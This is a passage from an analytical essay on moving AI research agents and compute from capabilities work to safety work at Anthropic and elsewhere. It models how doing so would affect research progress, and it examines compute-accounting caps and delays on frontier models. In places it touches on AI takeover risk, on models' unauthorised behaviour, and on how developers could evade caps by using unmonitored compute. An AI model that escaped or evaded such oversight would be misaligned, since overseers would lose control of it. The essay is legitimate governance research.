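| EconoTimes, no AI-driven safety work | 12% | 0% | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| EconoTimes, all safety work AI-driven | 12% | 6% | 3% | 9% | 3% |
| KSL, small AI-driven share | 10% | 1.2% | 4.4% | 10.4% | 5% |
| KSL, same share as the work Claude leads | 26% | 3.1% | 11.4% | 17.4% | 12% |
| KSL, largest possible share | 50% | 6% | 22% | 28% | 23% |

On EconoTimes' reading, the move exactly doubles safety's share if none of the AI-driven research was already safety work, and increases it by less if some was. On KSL's reading, the move more than doubles the share if AI-driven research takes more than about 14 percent of research compute.

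A research director could describe any of these changes as moving half the agents on capabilities to alignment, which sounds like a decision about labour. Compute in Anthropic's figures is classified by the purpose of the work, so the move would count as a transfer of compute from capabilities to safety, even if nobody moved any chips or changed a budget.

How much compute moves to safety depends on whether the agents' experiments move with them. These estimates assume that EconoTimes' 12 percent of research compute includes no safety work. If experiments account for four fifths of that 12 percent, the agents' inference is 2.4 percent of research compute. Moving half the agents without their experiments would then raise safety's share from 6 to 7.2 percent, and moving the experiments too would raise it to 12 percent. If the 12 percent is inference alone, moving half the agents would raise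 safety's share to 12 percent before they run any experiments. Giving them experiment compute at the ratio Dean forecast for early 2027, about 2.3 times their inference, would raise it to nearly 26 percent.

None of these percentages measures how much capabilities research would slow, which also depends on how much the reassigned agents had been contributing.

Anthropic seems to put a high value on the compute it now uses for capabilities. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticized the company for, among other things, its massive internal spending on speeding up AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this was ordinary business and predated his September call for developers to slow down together (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

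### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to Superalignment, a safety research team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. Fortune (2024) reported the following May that, according to everyone it interviewed, the team had never received anything close to that amount.

One of them said OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or just 1 or 2 percent a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent. That share breaks the promise under the first two interpretations but is consistent with the third.

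The promised compute would also have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grew, because it was 20 percent of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute tripled every year, as its spending on compute has done more recently, that amount would be less than 7 percent of the total after one year and about 2 percent after two. OpenAI's percentages can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6 percent, which is a share of research compute only. If half of Anthropic's compute served customers, the 6 percent would be 3 percent of its total compute.

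OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra GPUs in between. According to Quartz, which summarised Fortune's reporting, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, repeatedly turned down the team's requests. According to OODA Loop, which also relayed another outlet's report, the refusals kept the team from doing its work and were among the reasons several members resigned that May. One of them, Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team after he and Sutskever left. That August, Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had since left, including the company's cofounder John Schulman.

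These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources and don't show what the team would have achieved with more chips. But they describe a safety team that had some of the field's best-known researchers and too little compute for them. Reassigned agents could end up in the same position. The inference compute they run on moves with them automatically, but somebody still has to approve their experiments and may be weighing each request against a capabilities project. The queue would be much longer with thousands of agents submitting requests instead of a few dozen people.

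### What other developers publish

KSL calls Anthropic's figures one of the most detailed public views into how leading companies develop AI. OpenAI has not published what share of its compute goes to safety. The day before Anthropic's figures came out, OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. These reports may help outsiders judge whether OpenAI's agents are safe to rely on for research, but not how much compute they use.

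No law has filled the gap. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues wrote that outsiders relied almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases to learn about automated AI research, and that recent transparency laws did not focus on it. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) argues that companies already know how much compute they used to train each model and could publish the figures immediately. Those figures would help show how much of a developer's compute goes to its largest training runs, but not how it divides the rest among agents, experiments and safety work. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes regular, audited reports of that division.

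Even if every developer published the share of its research compute that goes to safety, the figures would be hard to compare. According to IT之家, Anthropic acknowledges that comparisons between companies need common methods and independent checks. If two companies each used 6 percent of their research compute for pure safety work and 10 percent for safety work that also serves other purposes, one following Anthropic's rule would report 6 percent, while one that counted all the mixed work as safety would report 16 percent.

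## The dispute over Anthropic's faster research, and the price of one more agent

How much a developer slows its capabilities research by reassigning agents depends on how much those agents were speeding it up. In November 2026 METR, which had far more access to Anthropic than outsiders usually get, published an estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, replied that Anthropic's growing supply of research compute had caused much of it. He based his reply on a model that also gives a price for the compute that agents use.

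### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

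Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to METR, much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it might not settle the dispute.

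The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to compare models' capabilities. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

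The 80 percent is a guess about the current acceleration, and METR calls it substantially uncertain. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the first speedup in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are redacted, so readers can roughly check the doubling but not the 80 percent. Cotra (2026), who points out the redaction in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works at METR but was not part of the project and has not seen the full report.

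METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and it expected no significant one in experiment compute. If that is right, Anthropic's agents shouldn't often be stuck waiting for chips, so few would be surplus for the reason the surplus argument gives. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

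### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more research compute too. More ideas are worth testing, so each chip that tests them is worth more. To divide the credit, he used a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

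In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt sets out how progress, the rate at which a developer improves its algorithms, depends on labour and experiment compute. Labour is measured by speed, so doubling it means that everyone at the company does everything twice as fast. Doubling both inputs doubles progress. Doubling only labour multiplies progress by 1.46, and doubling only experiment compute multiplies it by 1.37.

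In this model, the value of an extra chip depends on how much labour there is per chip. Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as productive. If the price of chips stays the same, the company will buy chips until it has *K* times as many, which returns labour per chip to its original level. Progress then speeds up by a factor of *K*^0.55 from labour and *K*^0.45 from compute, which multiply to *K*. On a logarithmic scale, 55 percent of the speedup comes from labour and 45 percent from compute.

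Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that Tadepalli applied this to Anthropic by dividing METR's 80 percent in the same proportions. This attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to research compute, leaving 20 percent for other causes. METR's point about training compute doesn't contradict this split, because training compute and research compute can grow at different rates. Its forecast that experiment compute won't be a bottleneck doesn't contradict the split either, because Anthropic may avoid a bottleneck by continuing to buy more.

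Some of METR's interviews support him. One Anthropic researcher described colleagues as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Others said they could now try many more ideas at once, which takes more compute unless each experiment is smaller.

### How firm is "below half"?

Tadepalli assumes that each additional chip costs the same as the last. He accepts that this is probably false, because the company has to buy more chips in a tight market or take them from training and customers. If each chip costs more than the last, the company adds less compute, and AI's share of the credit is larger. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80 percent only if the cost of the next chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute.

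That calculation seems to concern only the part of the acceleration that AI and research compute explain together. If other causes still account for 20 percent of the total, AI's 80 percent share of the rest is 64 percent of the whole. AI's share of the whole stays below half, as in Tadepalli's headline result, only if the cost of the next chip rises by less than about 15 percent with each doubling. That condition looks hard to meet with GPUs in short supply in 2026. A share between 50 and 65 percent seems at least as plausible as his 44 percent, though both are well below METR's 80 percent.

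Anthropic might also have been slow to move compute into research. Tadepalli thinks this is unlikely, because he would be shocked if developers weren't closely watching their compute allocation every month. AI would account for 80 percent of the joint effect only if, after a year, Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment.

METR's figure could also hold if labour had a much larger exponent, such as 0.9. Tadepalli objects that developers spend less on staff than on research compute. If they spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labour's exponent should be below 0.55. That evidence is weaker for Anthropic, because Epoch AI can't separate the company's staff costs from its other expenses.

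METR does not appear to have replied. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of the extra research compute, because the compute was worth buying only once AI had made researchers faster. If so, the two sides are answering different questions. Suppose AI and the extra compute together doubled the pace of research. Without AI, Anthropic would not have bought the extra compute either, so AI caused the whole doubling. But with AI agents and no extra compute, the pace would have risen only 1.46-fold.

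### Dividing one pool of compute

Greenblatt's model can also find the best division of compute between agents and experiments, which Dean's forecast left to judgement. Suppose they share an amount of compute *C*, with *A* for agents and the rest for experiments. Each unit of compute given to agents supplies *k* units of labour, and people supply *h* units. Then:

progress ∝ (*h* + *kA*)^0.55 × (*C* − *A*)^0.45

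The split is at its best when moving a little compute in either direction changes nothing. That happens when the proportional gain from one more unit for agents equals the proportional loss from one unit fewer for experiments:

0.55*k* / (*h* + *kA*) = 0.45 / (*C* − *A*)

Solving for *A* gives:

*A* = 0.55*C* − 0.45*h*/*k*

The quantity *h*/*k* is the compute it would take to replace all the people with agents. If people contribute nothing, *h*/*k* is zero and agents should get 55 percent of the compute. The more people contribute, the less compute agents should get. If replacing the people would take more than about 1.2 times *C*, the developer shouldn't run any agents, which is roughly what Ruthenis argued in January 2025.

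On one reading of Anthropic's figures for one week in July 2026, AI-driven research used 12 percent of research compute. Suppose all of this was agent inference and 12 percent is the best share for agents. Experiments then have 88 percent of *C*. Taking 1 percent of *C* from experiments cuts their compute by 1/88, which slows progress by 0.45/88, or about 0.5 percent. Taking the same compute from agents slows progress by the same amount, because at the best split the two uses are equally valuable at the margin.

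If the 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform in August used the whole 12 percent, then 1 percent of *C* would run 2,500 of them. Moving those 2,500 to safety for a year would mean losing about two days of progress on algorithms. Moving half of all the agents would slow that progress by 3.1 percent, or about 11 days a year. The loss is small but not zero, and it doesn't depend on whether any of the agents are waiting.

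### Does a 12 percent share make sense?

For 12 percent to be the best share, *h*/*k* must be about 0.96*C*. People would then supply 0.96 units of labour for every 0.12 from agents, or 89 percent of the total. Agents would add only about 13 percent to what people could do alone.

Nearly every estimate of AI's effect on Anthropic's researchers is higher. In the spring, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview seemed to report a fourfold productivity gain, based on a staff survey. Redwood Research reports that Greenblatt's own guess is about 1.55-fold. Kwa (2026), of METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He calculates that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree.

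METR's later finding implies more. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and a third to larger training runs. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must therefore improve 2.5 times as fast for the pace of AI progress to double. That takes 5.3 times as much labour with no extra experiment compute. If experiment compute grows as fast as labour, as Tadepalli expects, 2.5 times as much of both is enough.

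Cotra gets a higher figure. She treats labour and experiment compute as equally important and estimates that labour initially had to increase four- to ninefold to double the pace of progress. The faster progress has since used up easier ideas, so she thinks the increase needed by now may be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

The table shows what each estimate would mean for the best split. The last column assumes that agents have only 12 percent of *C* now.

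| Estimate | Increase in labour | People's share of labour | Best share for agents | Loss if agents give up 1% of *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to make 12% the best share | 1.13-fold | 89% | 12% | 0.5% |
| Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.55-fold | 65% | 30% | 1.6% |
| Doubled pace, compute grows with labour | 2.5-fold | 40% | 42% | 2.8% |
| Doubled pace, compute unchanged | 5.3-fold | 19% | 50% | 3.8% |
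| Cotra's estimate | 10-fold | 10% | 52% | 4.2% |

Taking 1 percent of *C* from experiments causes a 0.5 percent loss in every row. If labour has increased 2.5-fold, agents are therefore more than five times as valuable at the margin as experiments. In the test that Halstead proposed for the AI Futures Project's model, experiments would have to gain more than five accelerators to make up for each one that agents lost, which would indicate a shortage of agents rather than a surplus.

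Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute somewhat plausible. With those values, a 12 percent share is best if agents have increased labour 1.47-fold, which is close to his guess for the spring. But the 12 percent is still inconsistent with every estimate based on METR's report.

### Perhaps Anthropic should run more agents

One explanation is that agents are underused. Models improved quickly in 2026, so the best share of compute to give agents may have been much higher in July than in January. Spending on agents by OpenAI's researchers doubled roughly every month into the autumn, as one would expect if the company had too few agents. Agents also need human supervision, and security rules can limit where they run. But Tadepalli believes that developers watch their compute allocation closely, which would make a large, lasting mistake less likely.

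If agents are underused, moving them to safety work slows progress substantially unless the developer replaces them. For example, if labour has increased 2.5-fold and half the agents leave, progress falls by 18 percent if nobody replaces them. If the developer starts the same number of new agents on chips taken from experiments, progress falls by 3.1 percent.

### Perhaps the last agents add little

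The formula also assumes that every agent adds as much labour as the one before. Greenblatt measures the speed of the whole company, and he stresses that hiring ten times as many people is much less useful than making everyone ten times as fast. The same is surely true of agents, because they can duplicate each other's work and somebody has to combine their results.

If agents' combined labour grew with the square root of their number, as in the AI Futures Project's model, the last agent would add half as much as the average one. A 12 percent share would then be best if agents had increased labour about 1.3-fold. For 12 percent to be best after a 2.5-fold increase, the last agent would have to add less than a fifth as much as the average one.

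Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a reason returns might fall that fast. He treats research as many different tasks, only some of which AI can do. Additional agents speed up those tasks, but the tasks only people can do limit how much total output can rise. With the degree of substitution between tasks that he uses, an unlimited supply of agents able to do a quarter of the tasks would raise research output only about 2.1-fold. If they could do half the tasks, the increase would be about sixfold.

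Once agents are close to such a limit, extra ones are surplus, even with plenty of experiment compute. They become useful again when a new model can do more of the tasks. The same agents might add a lot to alignment research if people still did most of it themselves, though the design of evaluations could set a similar limit there.

Tadepalli's paper counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it can't show how best to split compute between agents and experiments. He leaves it to future research to model how developers divide compute among all its uses.

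### How well labour substitutes for compute

The remaining explanation is that Greenblatt's formula overstates how easily labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages and a cost-minimising developer responds by using 1 percent more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 1, as in Greenblatt's formula. If the developer uses 2 percent more, the elasticity is 2, and the two inputs replace each other more easily.

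An elasticity of zero means that the developer needs labour and experiment compute in fixed proportion, as in the earlier 100-unit example. With any elasticity below 1, extra labour can raise progress only up to a limit while experiment compute stays the same.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of compute. They had 27 observations and used two versions of the model:

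| Version | What labour combines with | Elasticity | Standard error | Standard error allowing for poor data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Frontier experiments | Number of experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

In the baseline version, compute and labor look like good substitutes, because companies increased compute per employee more than proportionally as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The second version accounts for the growth of frontier models, which has made experiments close to the size of the latest model more expensive even though compute is cheaper, because each one takes far more compute than it did a few years ago. Once Whitfill and Wu control for training compute, companies' choices hardly respond to prices, and the estimated elasticity of substitution is −0.10. Their model doesn't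 allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that companies use compute and labor in fixed proportions.

Both results are open to doubt. Controlling for training compute changed the baseline version's estimate, which shouldn't have happened if that version were right. The frontier version relies more heavily on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a media report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A different constant ratio wouldn't change the estimates, but a ratio that varied over time could. The assumption also fixes the number of frontier experiments a company can run, which is one of the two inputs whose relationship they are trying to measure.

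Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no labour before 2025, so the data covers only human labour. Agents could substitute for experiments better than people do, for example by predicting the results of large runs from much smaller ones. But one researcher Forethought interviewed said that some techniques work only at large scale, and that training with human feedback might not improve a model as weak as GPT-2.

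Those interviews give another rough estimate of the elasticity. In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading companies to imagine 30 copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast. They expected AI progress to speed up 2- to 20-fold. Greenblatt's formula gives about 42-fold for 900 times the labour, though he trusts it only for increases below 30-fold. If the elasticity is constant and labour starts with the same weight of 55 percent, the interviewees' answers imply an elasticity of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. That range rests on five people's guesses about an imaginary company, but it falls between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates and suggests that labour and compute are complements, though not in fixed proportion.

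### A surplus agent on a valuable chip

Suppose agents have made labour four times as abundant while experiment compute has stayed the same, and agents use 12 percent of *C*. Before they arrived, labour and compute had Greenblatt's weights of 55 and 45 percent. The table shows how progress changes if the developer then takes 1 percent of *C* away from its capabilities agents and either moves it to safety or uses it for more capabilities experiments:

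| Elasticity | Moved to safety | Moved to experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (baseline estimate) | −4.6% | −4.4% |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | −3.5% | −3.0% |
| 0.5 | −1.5% | −0.7% |
| 0.25 | −0.1% | +1.0% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 0% | +1.1% |

Capabilities research loses less when agents leave if labour is a worse substitute for compute. At an elasticity of 0.25, moving a twelfth of the agents to safety slows it by only 0.1 percent, so most people would call those agents surplus. But the developer could have sped it up by 1 percent by using the same chips for experiments. Compared with that use of the chips, moving the agents to safety slows capabilities research by about 1.1 percent, roughly twice the 0.5 percent slowdown at the best split in Greenblatt's model.

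In this example, the developer has too many agents if the elasticity is below about 0.4, which is lower than the range the interviews suggest but well within the uncertainty of the frontier-experiments estimate. Under the same conditions, giving the reassigned agents their own experiments also slows progress more. Each 1 percent of *C* taken from capabilities experiments slows progress by 1.1 percent at an elasticity of zero, compared with 0.5 percent in Greenblatt's formula.

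A developer that behaves as Tadepalli expects wouldn't stay in the bottom rows for long, because it would buy more experiment compute as its agents added labour, giving them more to do. But if Whitfill and Wu's frontier version is right, buying chips may not be enough. A company that triples both its research compute and the size of its largest training run can run no more frontier experiments than before. If it has also doubled its number of agents, many of them could be surplus.

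## Proposals to limit capabilities research by counting compute

The number of agents on each kind of work is a poor guide to how fast a developer is improving its models, because an agent can be moved out of capabilities research while its experiments keep using compute there. In November 2026 Romeo Dean, who made the compute forecast for AI 2027, and his colleague Thomas Larsen proposed counting accelerator-hours instead. They want developers to publish audited accounts of how they use their compute, and then to move most of it out of capabilities research (Dean and Larsen 2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). Two weeks later Anthropic announced that it would hold back each new frontier model from capabilities research for 14 days and that it had delayed its next large training run, but neither step limits how much compute capabilities research can use.

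### What the developer would record

First, the developer logs every workload in GPU-hours (one accelerator running for one hour), along with the type of chip and the time. The other details depend on the type of workload:

| Workload | Main details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code and datasets, the agent that started the job, any jobs or agents the job started |
| Internal inference | API key, model, amount of text, transcript, research jobs launched |
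| Serving customers | Customer's key or login, model, amount of text, transcript, whether the text feeds into training |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, amount of text, transcript, the workloads it monitors |

The log has no transcript where the developer has agreed not to keep the text.

A research agent produces two kinds of entry in compute records. Its own reading and writing counts as internal inference, while its experiments count as research and development. Each entry refers to the other, so an auditor could add up the compute used by an agent and its experiments. Anthropic's figures for July are not detailed enough to do this.

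Next, the developer converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and people then sort the work into capabilities and everything else, and the developer estimates how much compute was idle. Perhaps every two weeks, it publishes the totals with an estimate of the error. Each report also includes short descriptions of about 30 projects that the developer counted as non-capabilities work, sampled at random in proportion to their compute. An outside auditor checks the result.

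Dean and Larsen want developers to publish the totals where false statements carry a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that developers publish under SB 53, a California law, and moving later to financial disclosures. A chief executive who could be liable for the figures would have a reason to check them internally.

### From 66 percent to 20

The proposal appeared a day later on the AI Futures Project's blog under the same title, where Larsen and Dean (2026) illustrate the change with an imaginary developer:

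| Share of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| **Total for capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Of the 46 percentage points of compute moved out of capabilities research, 32 go to customers and only 7 to non-capabilities research, which is mostly safety work. But safety research starts with so little compute that those 7 points nearly triple it. Its share of all research compute rises from 6 percent, the same share Anthropic reported for July, to 37 percent.

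Capabilities compute falls by 70 percent. Moving half of Anthropic's AI-driven capabilities research to safety would have cut capabilities compute by between 3 and 23 percent, depending on how one reads the July figures. As a rough estimate, algorithms would improve at about 43 percent of their former speed under Greenblatt's formula if the 70 percent cut reduced agents and experiments equally and people supplied 40 percent of research labour.

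Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, by a year. They think that is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

A cap set as a percentage of compute also allows more capabilities research as the developer grows. If its compute triples in a year, as OpenAI's spending on compute has been doing, 20 percent of the new total is 60 percent of the old one. The developer would have almost as much compute for capabilities research as it had before the cap, along with better models and chips.

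### One agent in the log

Suppose an agent uses 1.3 H100-equivalents for its own inference and 3.3 for its experiments, as Dean forecast for early 2027. Over a two-week reporting period, it uses 437 H100-hours for inference and 1,109 for experiments, all for capabilities research. The developer then moves the agent to alignment.

The inference entry changes less than one might expect. The agent can keep the same key, model and chips, and its work is still internal inference. The transcript changes, as do the links to any experiments, and the classifier should now count the 437 hours as non-capabilities work. What happens to the other 1,109 hours depends on what the developer does with the experiment slots:

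| After the move (H100-hours in two weeks) | Capabilities | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Other capabilities agents use the experiment slots | 1,109 | 437 |
| The agent takes its experiment compute with it | 0 | 1,546 |
| The developer also starts a replacement agent for capabilities | 1,546 | 437 |

In the first case, the same hours of capabilities experiments appear in the log under another agent's name. In the last case, capabilities research loses no compute, and the extra 437 hours come from chips that would otherwise serve customers or sit idle.

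A developer that promised to assign half its agents to alignment research could keep the promise while giving the other half more experiments or running them faster. It could also add slow copies to the alignment half. A cap on compute counts all of this in the same unit, so the developer can't evade it by relabelling agents or changing their speed.

If the developer is at its cap, moving the agent to alignment frees 437 hours for other capabilities work. The move therefore doesn't reduce capabilities compute, though it may still slow progress if the agent was better than whatever replaces it. A surplus agent adds almost nothing but uses capped hours that could go to experiments, so even a developer that cared only about capabilities would have a reason to move surplus agents to alignment, provided it had uncapped compute to run them on.

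Extra compute for safety research would often have to come from customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In Gan's model, the first leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, while the second delays them and gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. If the chance of catastrophe with capabilities research at full speed is 75 percent, using customers' compute for safety early on reduces it to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point. This result depends heavily on how much safety research achieves with extra compute, which nobody has measured well, but it is a reason to track compute for safety as closely as compute for capabilities.

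### When safety work improves the product

An agent might spend the morning speeding up a training run and the afternoon looking for deception in transcripts. The developer can log these as separate workloads and classify each one. Classification is harder when a single piece of work advances both capabilities and safety, as in the earlier example of fixing a training task on which models cheat.

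Dean and Larsen count any compute with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities compute, even if it also helps safety. All the inference and experiments for such work would therefore come under the cap. In its July figures, Anthropic also counts work that helps both equally as capabilities work, but Dean and Larsen's rule would include even an alignment project that improves the product only slightly.

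Taken literally, the rule could exclude a lot of alignment research. All 1,601 methods in Anthropic's August study involved training a model to behave better, and customers would presumably pay more for a model that is less sycophantic or harder to hijack. Such work would have to compete for capped compute with research meant only to make models more capable. Reading transcripts or writing proofs would be much easier to classify as safety work.

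Dean and Larsen's definitions of the categories are looser than the rule. They allow non-capabilities research to have "minimal" effects on capabilities, and require only that internal inference for safety have no "significant" effects. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard, and think the exact line matters little as long as nobody can use the uncapped compute for work that helps capabilities a lot. That seems right for slowing capabilities research, but the choice between "any" and "significant" could determine how much compute alignment agents get for experiments. Developers would also have an incentive to describe borderline projects as safety work, because compute counted as safety work doesn't use up the cap.

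### How far the numbers could be trusted

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real cap would put developers under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. If this means 6 percent of all compute, a developer that reported using 20 percent of its compute for capabilities research could be using 26 percent. Six percent is as much as Dean once expected research agents to use in total, so the audit could verify a large cut in capabilities compute but not a modest shift of agents to safety work. If it means 6 percent of the capabilities figure, the error in this example would be only about one percentage point.

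Dean and Larsen are most worried about misclassified capabilities work and about compute outside the developer's own accounts. For example, an agent that a developer rents from a competitor would appear in the competitor's log as serving a customer. Either problem could arise without anyone intending to deceive, as staff come to favour whatever makes the figures look better. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly that they are doing neither, though executives could still lie and employees could hide work from them. They also say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

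Promises about models or agents face a similar problem. As Lifland argued earlier in November, a developer can break almost any restriction on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. To verify that a company isn't using its newest model for research, auditors would have to check all its internal workloads. They would also have to check that it wasn't using the version it sells, or another company's model, to do the work.

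### Anthropic's 14-day wait

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws to slow the development of the most capable models, along with voluntary steps by the company. One law would make developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a shorter version of this wait.

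For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). During that time, the new model can still do alignment research or serve customers, older models can continue capabilities research, and the accelerators can continue to run capabilities experiments.

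During those two weeks, agents running the new model are free for alignment in one sense, because Anthropic has already ruled out using them for capabilities. But their accelerators could run the previous model's capabilities agents instead, so using them for alignment still means giving up some capabilities research. The wait temporarily moves the best available labour to alignment, but it doesn't require Anthropic to move any compute.

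Anthropic's wording also differs from Dean and Larsen's rule on mixed work, because it depends on the research's aim rather than its effects. Under Anthropic's wording, an agent could use the new model to repair that flawed training task on the first day if the purpose was safety, even though the repair would also make the next model more useful.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a stricter design, in which a developer could use a new model internally only for safety testing until the wait was over, except in emergencies. Alignment agents would also have to wait to use the new model. The developer could keep training the model, because blocking training would let improved algorithms pile up unused. The post notes that the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* briefly discusses a much longer wait, in which only AIs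 at least nine months old could help with AI research.

### What the training delay leaves running

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. The company could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

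The AI Futures Project estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive if the company delayed the new run. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the group's model slightly underestimates this figure. He describes the company as delaying the run "while not stopping R&D", so agents can keep looking for better algorithms and running experiments, and the new run can use whatever they find when it starts. In his earlier post, Lifland called this build-up of unused progress a "software overhang".

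A rough calculation gives a longer delay. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, so if Anthropic permanently stayed six weeks behind on training compute, progress would be about two weeks behind. The lower estimate makes more sense if Anthropic largely catches up, for example because it has more chips by January and can do a larger run or finish it sooner.

Amodei did not say in his announcement of the delay what the accelerators will do in the meantime. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use the compute for post-training, as it might have done anyway. Others replied that a fake pause would damage trust in the company and that an employee would probably expose it. But the delay can be real even if the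 chips are still used for capabilities work, much as OpenAI's teams found other uses for most of the compute that Astra lost in August. Pretraining, post-training and capabilities experiments all count as capabilities in Dean and Larsen's accounts, so moving chips from one to another wouldn't change the published total.

Anthropic has also moved people to safety work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and that more than 100 others were following. This could slow capabilities research more than the training delay does, particularly if good judgement about experiments is scarce. But as with agents, their former colleagues could take over their experiment budgets.

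### Comparing the delays

The 14-day wait would matter more than the training delay if Anthropic kept it up, because it applies to each new frontier model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model for waits of 14 and 60 days. Its title refers to artificial superintelligence. The table sets their results beside the group's own estimates:

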